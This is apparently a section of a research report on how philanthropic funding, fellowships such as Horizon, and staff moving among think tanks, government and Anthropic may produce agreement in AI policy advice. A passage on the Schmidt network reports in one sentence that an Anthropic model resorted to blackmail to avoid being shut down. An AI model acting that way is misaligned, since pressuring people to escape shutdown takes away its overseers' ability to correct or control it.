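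Weiss-Blatt's October 2026 total of $2.88 billion mixes grants already made with projections, so comparing it with the half billion of 2023 does not show that spending grew almost sixfold. Projections can add a large amount to such a total. Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. That would be more than a third of Weiss-Blatt's total, and grantees will spend some of the money over several years.

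Neither total is a good measure of think-tank funding. The documented grants to CSET, RAND and CNAS come to about $143 million since 2019, or 5% of $2.88 billion, and part of that $143 million went to training and to research on other subjects. Some of the largest recent grants went to technical laboratories, including $160 million to one new organisation that works on alignment. The $143 million is the sum relevant to the agreement between the reports, and it is large for a field in which $1.7 million a year can pay for a whole team.

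## How fellowships train and place authors and their readers

A funder can also shape policy advice by paying to train the people who write it and the officials who read it. The best-known such programme in American AI policy is the Horizon Fellowship, run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit. The institute trains specialists in AI and biotechnology and pays their salaries while they work in federal agencies, in Congress or at think tanks. Coefficient Giving paid for the first class in 2022.

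### From application to job

Horizon recruited its 2027 class in the summer of 2026. According to the call reproduced in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), applicants choose a track in the executive branch, Congress or think tanks. They answer written questions, attend interviews, supply references and complete a short paid work test. Horizon wants people who know a technology well from a job, a course or private study, and doesn't require policy experience.

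| Level | Typical experience | Base salary | First term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Under 3 years, no PhD | $78,000 | 6 months, at think tanks only |
| Fellow | 3 years or more, or a PhD | $130,000 | 12 months |
| Senior fellow (new) | 12 years or more | $190,000 or more | 12 months |

Most Horizon fellows earned $105,000 in 2023, when co-founder Remco Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he didn't want to pay so much that he attracted people who would refuse a government salary afterwards (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023). All fellows also get $17,000 towards benefits. The AI Rapid Response Fellowship, a newer scheme for experienced people to work on AI security in the executive branch, has a starting salary of $170,000, or $250,000 for senior fellows, according to Ogar (*Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026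 (Funded)*, 2026).

Training for the main fellowship takes roughly ten weeks, part-time and mostly online, so fellows can keep their jobs. They learn how the federal government works and how to write for policymakers, and they hear from guest speakers. After that, they spend a weekend in Washington meeting dozens of experts. Fellows then have about two months to find a host. They decide where to apply, and Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews. Most get several offers, and nearly all find a place. Horizon pays their salary once the job begins, and the host supervises their work.

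Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026), a job advertisement from January 2026, says that the organisation had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was preparing 35 more, its largest class so far. Horizon's call for 2027 says that over 90% of alumni moved into full-time policy or government jobs. That figure doesn't measure the effect of the training, because Horizon deliberately picks people who are willing to stay in public service, and many of them might have found such jobs without Horizon's help.

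### How shared training could make reports agree

Horizon says its training covers how government works more than what it should do. Such training could still make reports resemble one another, because people who learn to write memos the same way will tend to propose measures that an existing office can carry out with its current powers. Chip export controls and model testing fit this pattern, since the Commerce Department already does both. A new liability regime or an international treaty fits less well, and a trained memo writer may drop such ideas early without deciding that they are wrong.

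Guest speakers and mentors spread arguments more directly. If thirty fellows hear one persuasive talk on the security of model weights, several may repeat its argument in later work, along with any mistake in it. Fellows can also stay in contact after the program ends. Horizon describes a community of more than 100 fellows and alumni. By early 2026, its part-time Career Accelerator for people who want to enter the field had served more than 60 participants and committed about $400,000 in career grants. The accelerator offers participants an active Slack group and direct referrals to hiring managers, according to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator* (2026). Colleagues who talk every week share drafts and job leads, and learn which proposals others find naive.

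Fellows can also work either for organizations that brief policymakers or in the government offices that receive the briefings. Past hosts include the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, the Commerce Department, and the House committee on China. Some fellows move from a think tank to government. Brian O'Neil, a biosecurity graduate, was due to start at the Council on Strategic Risks, a think tank, and then go to the executive branch, according to Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O’Neil (’25) Enters the Policy World*.

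Suppose a think tank fellow recommends location checks on chips, and a former classmate who is a senator's trusted aide passes the report on to the senator with approval. If both learned the argument from the same speaker, the aide's approval adds little evidence for the recommendation, even though it seems like a second opinion.

The fellowship can explain at most part of the agreement on chip controls. When Muehlhauser wrote his list in April 2023, major controls were already in place and Horizon's first class was still in its first year of work. The fellowship could have helped maintain support for the controls, but it could hardly have helped create that support.

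The Horizon fellowship is more closely connected to another item in the sample, government AI talent. Before he founded Horizon, Zwetsloot led a CSET team that studied how the United States, and the government in particular, could get more AI scientists and engineers. CSET later recommended scholarships in return for government service. The fellowship and the recommendation probably both come from that research, so the fellowship's existence is not separate support for the recommendation.

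### Hosts, subjects and dissenters

All of this weakens once fellows start work, because the host sets their tasks. One fellow in the first class helped run a federal programme that supplied free COVID tests and masks. Zwetsloot's examples of other fellows' work include audits of AI tools for fairness, technology infrastructure in Africa and biotechnology research in Russia. None of this work is closely related to the recurring recommendations.

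The hosts also disagree with one another. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported in November 2025 that Horizon has placed fellows at RAND and at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. A fellow who writes what Heritage wants will agree with Heritage rather than with a classmate at RAND. The article also says that some fellows have published essays against heavy regulation of AI and against the apocalyptic arguments of some effective altruists. It names none of the essays, so it is hard to tell how common such dissent is, but even a few cases show that the training does not produce a single view.

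Hosts choose from a group that Horizon has already selected. If Horizon favours people who take catastrophic risk seriously, a host can set the topic and still get an analyst who already holds that view. Public debate about Horizon has mostly been over how it selects people and who funds it.

### The Politico investigation

The dispute began in October 2023, when Politico published Brendan Bordelon's investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Bordelon found Horizon fellows in the offices of Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators helping Majority Leader Chuck Schumer with AI legislation. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licences for AI companies, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked at the Pentagon, the State Department, RAND and CSET.

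Bordelon also found a document about the fellowship that the funder, then called Open Philanthropy, had last updated in August 2022. It said the programme would consider candidates who shared the funder's "interests in global catastrophic risks" and in the long-term effects of technology. It also said the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect "any particular worldview or affiliation". By the time of the investigation, Horizon's page about the fellowship no longer included the wording about shared interests. Spokespeople for both organisations told Bordelon that they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk.

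The document and the denial can both be accurate. A biologist who has spent years on pandemics may share the interest but believe that the danger from AI is exaggerated. But few people who think a subject is overblown would list it among their interests, so the wording probably put off some sceptics before anyone screened them. The wording is good evidence about the first class and much weaker evidence about later ones. The places where Horizon's call appears may also put off sceptics. An effective altruism website listed the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under "Global catastrophic risks", a label the site chose itself. University careers offices circulate Horizon's calls too.

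Two ethics experts objected to the arrangement. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has policy interests, or draft laws that might benefit their backers. Open Philanthropy said on its web page that it expected fellows to help with "drafting legislation". David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, called for full disclosure. He thought the use of Horizon suggested an attempt to mask the funder's role, and compared it to a pro-Israel lobby paying foreign policy staff through a foundation that looked independent.

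Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", that fellows held varied views on AI's dangers, and that Horizon didn't steer them to particular offices. He said Horizon now operated independently of its first funder, but did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of its money still came from that funder. Mike Levine, speaking for the funder, said it had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, even while Horizon's founders were consulting for it. He called the idea that money motivated the funder or its grantees "misguided".

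Levine's answer addresses only financial motives, but Stretton had also objected to policy interests, which the funder openly has. The senators' offices answered that objection better. Heinrich's spokesperson said the office's fellow always worked under senior aides, and Young's said theirs worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. An aide on the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which funds American chipmaking and research. The committee later hired that fellow full time.

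Other critics in the article worried more about where Congress would direct its attention than about ethics rules. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, feared that Congress would spend its limited time on distant dangers and neglect the harm AI already does. If he is right, the fellowship affects which recommendations reach legislators, even if every fellow gives honest advice.

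### The Examiner's findings

Two years later the Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Horizon's profiles of two fellows mentioned export controls. One fellow had done work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The other had studied whether the controls could reduce combined AI and biological risks while at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls for the Commerce Department. Both received offers to stay in government.

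The article also reported that while Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had a fellow in his office, the office worked with Elizabeth Warren's on letters raising concerns about Nvidia's dealings with China. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for top chips. His office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. The timing alone is weak evidence that the fellow did. Many Republican senators are hawkish on China without a fellow's influence, and an office already working on chips has a reason to ask for a fellow who understands them.

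Horizon told the newspaper that it does not "take or advance particular policy positions" and that both its fellows and its donors "span the ideological spectrum". The placements support the claim of political balance, but they don't show whether fellows share views found in both parties, such as support for export controls. When a Republican aide and a Democratic aide back the same chip bill, their agreement is weaker evidence for the bill if both came through the same fellowship.

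### Agencies and Congress have different rules

Both newspapers wrote that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay fellows in Congress as well as in the executive branch, but the law's text is narrower. *Assignments to and from States*, in the U.S. Code, lets universities, state and local governments and certain nonprofits lend staff to a "federal agency" for up to two years, extendable by two more. The definition of that term includes executive agencies, the courts, the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office. It doesn't name the House or the Senate, although the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, may add similar agencies of the legislative branch. Fellowships in senators' offices and on committees therefore appear to depend on each chamber's ethics rules.

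OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act* is the main guidance for agencies that borrow staff from other organisations. The agency and the lending organisation agree on whether the agency pays all, some or none of the cost. A lent employee must already have spent 90 days in a career position with the lender. OPM also tells agencies not to offer permanent jobs to people on assignment and not to use the programme to help people change careers. A fellowship meant to start government careers does not fit this guidance well if its fellows enter through the programme.

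Staff on loan must obey federal conflict-of-interest law, which bars them from working on matters in which their own organisation has a financial interest. Horizon has no obvious financial interest in chip controls, and a donor's belief that such controls prevent catastrophe is not a financial interest either. The law therefore does not cover the kind of influence that most worried Stretton.

On 1 July 2024 Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, asked the Commerce Department how it used the Act. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries* announced similar letters to the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Transportation. President Biden's order on AI had required federal agencies to take more than 100 actions. The White House had reported that agencies had finished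 everything due within 180 days, yet they had hired only 150 people for AI work. Cruz suggested that lent staff might have filled the gap, and asked for their names, duties and written agreements.

The number of hires is weak evidence because agencies could have given the work to existing employees, as Cruz's letter acknowledged (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz also concluded that large AI companies were shaping policy from inside the government, but his two examples of outside pay were people whom Schmidt and Moskovitz had funded, not staff on loan from a company. His complaint about secrecy was better supported, since agencies do not have to report these assignments to OPM and outsiders therefore have no central list from which to count them.

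The government, rather than a donor, sometimes covers the salary of someone assigned under the Act. Georgetown kept paying Ben Buchanan of CSET when he joined the Biden White House on such an assignment, but the government reimbursed the university every month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

Congress has stricter rules on paper. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* allows senators to accept fellows from programmes that mainly benefit the fellow's education. A fellow paid mostly by one company, individual or industry may not work on issues related to that funder's interest. The senator must also publicly report who pays the fellow and how much. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) tells members not to give fellows duties that would directly or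 indirectly benefit the sponsoring organisation.

Whether the Senate rule restricts Horizon's fellows depends partly on who funds Horizon. Moskovitz and Tuna's Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023, more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit. For 2024, Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage accounts for other donors, whose names do not appear in the listing. Horizon says it refuses money from anyone who wants to use the fellowship to influence specific policies. Whether the rule applies also depends on what counts as an interest. A wish to prevent AI disasters is an interest in AI legislation in the ordinary sense of the word, though it is not a commercial stake.

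### AAAS, TechCongress, RAND and the political right

Horizon and its funder both defended the fellowship by pointing to TechCongress, which supports technology fellows in Congress, and to the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), whose fellowships date from 1973. Horizon selects all its own fellows, whereas AAAS helps to place fellows who are selected and paid by more than 30 partner organisations, many of them scientific societies. An error of judgment at Horizon can therefore affect a whole class of fellows, rather than only those chosen by one partner.

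In *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, POGO examined 230 Senate placements by AAAS between 2008 and 2018 and found that only 30% of the fellows had filed both required ethics forms. Some named AAAS as their sponsor when another organisation was paying. One fellow received $60,000 from the American Nuclear Society during a year in which he worked on an energy bill that would probably have benefited its members. POGO also places fellows in Congress. It requires them to sign an agreement not to work on anything that benefits POGO, and limits its contact with them to employment matters.

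The programmes also have financial ties. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* records grants from Horizon of $240,000 to TechCongress's foundation and $150,000 to AAAS. These sums are too small to give Horizon control of either one, but they link it to programmes that its defenders cite as parallel cases. RAND's training in technology policy, which Coefficient supported in 2024, differs because RAND also publishes reports. Trainees who stay to do research there would have RAND as their teacher, employer and reviewer, which should align their work more closely than ten weeks of online classes would.

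Horizon also recruits with the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. The two invited applications for a workshop in Washington from 21 to 23 August 2026. According to Harvard's *AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop*, the programme included export controls, China's AI industry, cybersecurity, jobs and free speech. Some past participants have joined the foundation's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, and others have joined Horizon's programmes. Of the 42 people who attended the year before, some now work at or with the White House science office, the Heritage Foundation or CSIS. This mix makes it less likely that the network shares one political outlook. It also means that a conservative analyst and a centrist one may have first heard the case for chip controls at the same workshop.

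### Testing the effect on fellows' views

Most of the published evidence on Horizon concerns fellows' jobs rather than their opinions. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a review by the charity evaluator Founders Pledge, drew on interviews with fellows and people in the policy world. All the fellows interviewed felt that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, but Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence. The review does not compare fellows' policy views before and after the programme, or compare fellows with rejected applicants. Without one of those comparisons, nobody can tell whether fellows got their views from the training or already held them.

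Horizon already surveys its fellows, mentors and hiring managers, so it could add questions on policy. Asking applicants for their views on AI risk might look like the screening that Horizon denies doing, but an outside researcher could collect the answers and keep them from the selectors. The best comparison would be between applicants who narrowly got in and those who narrowly missed, because the two groups should start out much alike.

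The small number of fellows would make an effect hard to detect. Suppose half of the rejected applicants favour stricter chip controls a year later. With 35 people in each group, a study would have a good chance of detecting a difference only if about 80% of the fellows did. With all of the roughly 115 fellows from 2022 to 2026 and as many rejected applicants, it could detect a gap of about 18 percentage points, which would still be a large effect for ten weeks of part-time training and a one-year placement.

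## How staff carry ideas among think tanks, labs and government

Fellowships mostly move people near the start of their careers. Senior staff can carry an idea further, because they hire colleagues, choose what an organisation studies and sometimes help to write a rule that they or their colleagues once recommended. They take their reasoning with them when they change jobs, so a reader who counts how many organisations agree may count the same reasoning more than once.

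### Five careers

Jason Matheny has led both CSET and RAND. He ran the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which develops technology for American intelligence agencies, and became CSET's founding director in 2019. According to the *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) on Congress's website, he then led White House policy on technology and national security, and took over at RAND in July 2022. The Washington Examiner places his White House jobs between March 2021 and June 2022. RAND's *Leadership* page still lists him as president and chief executive in 2026.

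Matheny read RAND's research long before he became its president. Michael Leiter, who chairs RAND's board, called him "a voracious consumer of RAND analysis for decades", including during his time in government, in a statement carried by GovConWire's *Jason Matheny to Become RAND Corp. President, CEO*. So if Matheny and RAND's researchers now think alike, he may have brought his views to RAND or picked up theirs years earlier by reading their work.

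Jeff Alstott took a similar route, from the intelligence community to technology posts at the National Security Council and the White House science office, where Matheny also worked. At RAND he founded the Technology and Security Policy Center, to which Matheny assigned $6 million of Coefficient's money. While at RAND he was also running a technology forecasting programme at the National Science Foundation, according to SCAI's conference biography, *Jeff ALSTOTT* (2025). RAND has since built a larger centre for AI and security on the work of Alstott's centre and another one. Its founding director is Sella Nevo, according to RAND's *Staff*. Nevo and Alstott helped write the RAND study from which IFP took its security standard for data centres.

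Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan also went from CSET into the Biden administration. Buchanan had directed CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity. Chhabra later joined Anthropic, and Khan, who wrote much of CSET's early work on AI chips, later joined IFP. Former CSET staff have therefore worked at two other organisations in this comparison and at an AI company with its own views on chip policy.

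Career paths show where to look for a common argument, and chip controls are the obvious place to start. They don't show that anyone wrote or changed a particular report. RAND's president can't have shaped every page RAND publishes on AI. IFP's submission to the White House names no authors, so it doesn't show whether Khan worked on it.

### Chip controls from paper to rule to citation

CSET's researchers began publishing on AI chips in 2019. They argued that the United States and a few allies could slow China's progress by limiting exports, because these countries controlled steps in chipmaking that China could not soon reproduce, especially the manufacture of certain machines.

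A second body, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, soon took up a version of the idea and recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in its final report of March 2021. Matheny was a member of the commission while he was leading CSET. Congress had appointed him in 2018, according to ARLIS, a research laboratory at the University of Maryland.

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. Matheny had moved to RAND three months earlier, but Buchanan was still in the White House. The news site Semafor described Buchanan as "one of the key architects" of the effort to restrict chip exports, according to the Washington Examiner.

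The controls were more than two years old when the think tanks wrote to the Trump White House in March 2025. Anthropic also urged the new administration to keep export controls in place. A supporter of the policy could now cite CSET's papers, the commission's report, the federal rule, IFP's submission and Anthropic's letter, all of which come from bodies that have included people from CSET. If CSET had underestimated how quickly China could learn to build its own equipment, the commission and the White House could have picked up that mistake from people who already believed it, and later authors could have repeated it by treating the rule as settled policy.

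But the rule was not copied from a think-tank paper. Commerce has its own licensing staff, other departments have a say in export policy, and officials see intelligence that CSET's researchers could not publish. If those officials tested the argument before accepting it, their acceptance is separate evidence for it. Outsiders cannot easily tell how thoroughly they tested it, and CSET alumni in the White House would have been natural people for them to consult.

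Some of the evidence in later reports comes from events after 2022. IFP compares memory speeds on Chinese chips and on the H20, which Nvidia designed in response to the controls, so the comparison cannot have come from the early papers. IFP's calculation about shell companies also concerns a weakness in a later rule. Authors who examine what a control did give readers something new, even if they first met the idea at CSET, whereas those who cite the control only as a precedent show that a government adopted it but not whether it worked.

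An existing rule also makes agreement easier. Before October 2022, an analyst who wanted chip controls had to argue for imposing them. Afterwards, an analyst with mild doubts could ask for better controls without deciding whether the government should have imposed them. Such an analyst could easily support the request by Chilukuri and colleagues for "improved" controls. CSET, which helped to start the argument, is now more cautious about controls than several newer supporters.

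Readers also need to check which rule an author means. The Examiner writes that the Trump administration "ultimately rescinded the rule restricting chip exports". That January 2025 rule extended limits to most of the world. The restrictions on China were separate, so IFP could still ask for them to be tightened.

### The documents on Buchanan's secondment

In April 2026 the Washington Examiner reported on government documents it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They show that Matheny, while at the White House, brought in Buchanan from CSET, the centre Matheny had founded, to help craft AI policy. The newspaper linked this to three other points: CSET got nearly all its money at the time from what is now Coefficient Giving, Moskovitz invested in Anthropic at about the time the two men entered government, and Buchanan went on to support chip controls that Anthropic later defended.

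Buchanan replied that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He said he had worked throughout his career to keep the United States ahead of China in AI. He also pointed out that both Biden and Trump had used the same law to bring in AI experts.

People who repeat the Examiner's story may leave out its caution that the two men's ties to CSET do not mean the think tank or its donors dictated their opinions. The newspaper noted that donors often support people who already agree with them, and that, according to some critics, this still gives wealthy donors' preferences more weight in policy debates. In this report's terms, the Examiner was describing selection and warning readers not to assume influence.

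The public paid for Buchanan's White House work, since the government reimbursed Georgetown, and this counts in his favour. The timing also weighs against the idea that he served Anthropic. The controls came out in October 2022, before the company had released a Claude model to the public and more than two years before its letter supporting them. An investor could have foreseen a benefit, but the documents contain no sign that anyone asked Buchanan to provide one.

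The strongest finding in the documents concerns a hire Matheny made. He needed someone who understood AI and security, and chose a colleague from CSET, which had few rivals in that field. The choice was sensible, but it also made the White House less likely to hear from an analyst trained to doubt CSET's assumptions.

### Alstott's licensing proposal and the executive order

Staff can also circulate a proposal without publishing it. On 19 April 2023 Alstott, by then at RAND, emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations set up by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. According to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, the plan was meant to persuade Congress to pass licensing requirements that would "constrain the proliferation" of advanced systems. Alstott wrote that he had shared it with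 about "40 Hill staffers of both parties". He stressed that it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet."

RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, confirmed the email and said that Alstott wanted the document kept private because it was not yet final. Hiday said that the more than $15 million RAND received from Open Philanthropy that year did not affect its recommendations, and that strict guidelines prevent funders from influencing its analysis.

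Circulating a draft is ordinary practice, and the label was honest, but readers could not assume that the plan had passed the review RAND describes for its published studies. They knew the author's employer, and some would have given the plan extra credit for it. Forty congressional aides is a large audience for a private paper, and an aide who had read it in April would have heard similar advice several times by the autumn. Matheny recommended licensing to the House Science Committee and in The Washington Post. Paul Scharre of CNAS, whose work had received a grant from the same funder in 2020, also argued for it. In September Alstott testified about AI's existential risks to a Senate subcommittee. Senator Mitt Romney said that the testimony of Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

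Muehlhauser's list, published in the same month as Alstott's email, also included licences for frontier models. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for them in 2023 too, so support for the idea extended beyond Coefficient and its grantees.

Despite this advocacy, licensing did not become a recurring recommendation. Of the four groups compared in detail, only Gladstone asks for it. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". A well-connected group can therefore promote an idea for months without the rest of its network adopting it. Authors may also have dropped licensing because it had little chance under a Republican administration, in which case their silence in 2025 is weak evidence of what they believed.

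Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND staff had helped to draft President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, including its requirement that developers report to the government on their most powerful models. RAND said that sharing research and recommendations with policymakers is its normal work. If Politico's report is correct, a RAND author who later cited the order in support of reporting requirements would partly be citing colleagues.

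The order had less time than the chip rules to become a starting point for other authors. Trump revoked it in January 2025, two months before the think tanks sent their advice. Groups that asked for government testing of frontier models could still point to the AI Safety Institute, which survived, but could not assume the new White House wanted it. Existing policy therefore explains less of their agreement on testing than of their agreement on chips.

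### Think-tank heads on Anthropic's trust

Three heads of think tanks have also helped to oversee an AI company while running their own organisations, by serving on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its sale of shares, the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the company's directors.

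| Trustee | Post when appointed | Time on the trust |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | President and chief executive of RAND | 2023, as one of the first trustees |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive of CNAS | Since June 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President of the Carnegie Endowment | January to August 2026 |

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees choose their successors in consultation with the company. When Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in 2026, Anthropic explained that trustees hold no equity, do not share in profits and are paid only for their time and service. The trust's shares carry no economic rights. These terms rule out the simplest suspicion, that a think tank's head who serves as a trustee would grow richer if a policy raised Anthropic's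 share price.

A trustee of Anthropic's trust still has reason to care whether the business survives. The trust's legal purpose is to see that Anthropic responsibly balances its stockholders' financial interests with those of the people it affects, and a trustee who takes this purpose seriously cannot ignore the company's survival. Trustees can also encounter ideas through the trust. In its original announcement, Anthropic gave two examples of what trustees might press for: careful evaluation of future models for catastrophic risks and "nation-state level security". Both resemble recurring recommendations in AI security reports. Matheny and Fontaine probably knew the case for them long before becoming trustees, so the resemblance may have more to do with why Anthropic wanted people like them than with what they learned there.

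RAND reviewed Matheny's seat as a trustee for conflicts of interest, and Hiday called him a "financially disinterested trustee". But Matheny left in December 2023, about three months after joining, to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work. His departure suggests that a position without shares can still be a problem for someone whose organisation advises the government on rules for the company.

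Fontaine has stayed on Anthropic's trust, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, listed him among its four members that October. When Anthropic announced his appointment, it described his experience at the National Security Council, at the State Department and in Congress. CNAS sent its advice to the White House three months before he joined, so his seat cannot explain why Chilukuri and colleagues wanted chip controls or better security for models. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* came out five months after he joined. Whatever the rules on editorial control, a CNAS analyst who criticises Anthropic is now criticising a company whose directors the analyst's own chief executive helps to choose. That would lead some analysts, though not all, to pick another topic.

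Cuéllar's case also tests the financial terms. When he became a trustee on 21 January 2026, he was due to leave Carnegie in July for two posts at Stanford, according to Anthropic (2026). He also chaired the board of the Hewlett Foundation, a donor to CSET. Dastin (2026) reported in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* that Anthropic named him its first chief global affairs officer on 4 August. Anthropic said he had stepped down from the trust to take the job. He leads the company's policy work and government relations, and reports to its president, Daniela Amodei, who had welcomed him to the trust in January.

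Nothing in Anthropic's announcements suggests that Cuéllar expected a job when he became a trustee. Still, the rule against holding a financial stake applies to trustees while they serve, and it appears not to have stopped him from joining the company's staff soon afterwards. A cooling-off period would reduce this worry, but Anthropic would then have to hire someone it knew less well. Carnegie reports published while Cuéllar was both Carnegie's president and an Anthropic trustee are worth checking for this tie. Those published after he left Carnegie do not share it in the same way.

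### The Schmidt network

Eric Schmidt built a comparable network earlier, and Matheny belonged to part of it. Schmidt chaired the commission on AI to which Congress had appointed Matheny (CSET's *Jason Matheny* also lists him as a member). The other commissioners included executives of Google, Oracle and Amazon, which compete for defence contracts. Winters (2022) wrote in *Playing Both Sides* that these companies stood to profit from the commission's advice, which centred on more AI research and competition with China. Winters was a lawyer at EPIC, a privacy group that favours stricter rules for AI and had won a court order opening the commission's meetings and records to the public.

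By September 2021 the commission was claiming on Twitter that its work had "inspired hundreds of bills". Schmidt, his co-chair Robert Work and its executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, then set up the Special Competitive Studies Project, with money from a fund run by Schmidt and his wife. A legislator who receives similar advice from the commission's report and the new project is hearing from largely the same leaders both times, although only the commission had public authority.

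Winters, relying on reporting by Politico's Alex Thompson, described how Schmidt's philanthropy, Schmidt Futures, also indirectly paid Marc Aidinoff's salary while he worked in the White House science office, where he later became chief of staff. Other staff had similar arrangements. The office's lawyers urged one employee to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt Futures funded. This is a closer financial tie than the one in the Buchanan documents, because a donor with investments in AI companies was helping to pay people in the office that advised the president on technology.

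Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the critic of Horizon who co-wrote Biden's blueprint on AI rights, told Politico that Coefficient was following "the same playbook". The methods are alike, but Schmidt's network and Coefficient's have wanted different things. According to Winters, Schmidt's project published a blog post that described protective regulation of AI as a product of "FOMO" (the fear of missing out) and "virtue signaling", shortly before several of Coefficient's grantees argued for licences. The difference also showed at the project's AI exhibition in Washington in June 2025. Goldman (2025), in *Big AI isn’t just lobbying Washington—it’s joining it*, found that speakers there talked about beating China and that nobody was worrying about a new Anthropic model that had resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down.

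Agreement across the two networks should count for more than agreement within either, since each has reasons to resist the other's favourite measures. Chip controls have support in both, from Schmidt in *Superintelligence Strategy* and from think tanks that Coefficient has funded. However, the networks were never fully separate. Matheny was on Schmidt's commission while running a centre that Coefficient had paid to launch, and Schmidt later gave money to the same centre. Both networks also assume that the United States must stay ahead of China, so neither is well placed to notice if that assumption is wrong.

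### The case for movement

People who defend these careers first cite Washington's shortage of staff who understand the technology. Both supporters and critics of Coefficient's network told Politico that it had grown largely because of this shortage. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, said that ideally government offices would have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower them. If Matheny had refused to hire anyone from CSET, he might have had to hire someone from a chip company or go without anyone who could judge the chip companies' claims.

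The shortage of experts also makes independent advice harder to get. When only a few people can assess a chip rule, many of them will know one another, whatever their motives, and an official who wants a second opinion will often get it from a colleague of the person who gave the first. Spending more on government experts would help only if some of them had learned the subject outside this group.

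Experience in government can also improve advice. Jim Mitre, who wrote the RAND paper in the sample with Joel Predd, had spent more than a decade in senior jobs at the Defense Department. He was executive director of the 2018 National Defense Strategy and advised the deputy secretary on data and AI. Between government posts he worked at Govini, a data company. When RAND made him its chief research officer in January, Matheny praised his "deep understanding of policymaking" (RAND, 2026). An author with that background knows which office would have to carry out a recommendation and how long hiring the staff would take, and many think-tank proposals fail on those points.

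The same experience gives former officials a stake in their own past decisions. Someone who helped design a control will know its weaknesses better than an outsider, but may find it hard to conclude it was a mistake. Readers can therefore learn more from a former official who reports that a measure failed than from one who asks for its renewal. Advice on how to administer a rule falls in between, since it draws on knowledge few others have, and its author doesn't have to defend the original decision.

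## Studies of whether funding and affiliation change what researchers conclude

Grants, fellowships and job moves could all lead authors to agree, but few studies have measured how much they change what people write about AI policy. Researchers in medicine, economics, nuclear policy and climate politics have studied similar questions for longer, and their results give some idea of what to expect.

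Most of these studies compare the conclusions of researchers who have a tie to an interested party with those of researchers who don't. A difference may come from influence, but it can also come from selection, since a company can fund research on its most promising drug. Few studies separate the two by keeping the question the same while the funder changes, or by following the same researchers before and after they receive funding.

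### Medicine

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, published the review. The 75 papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

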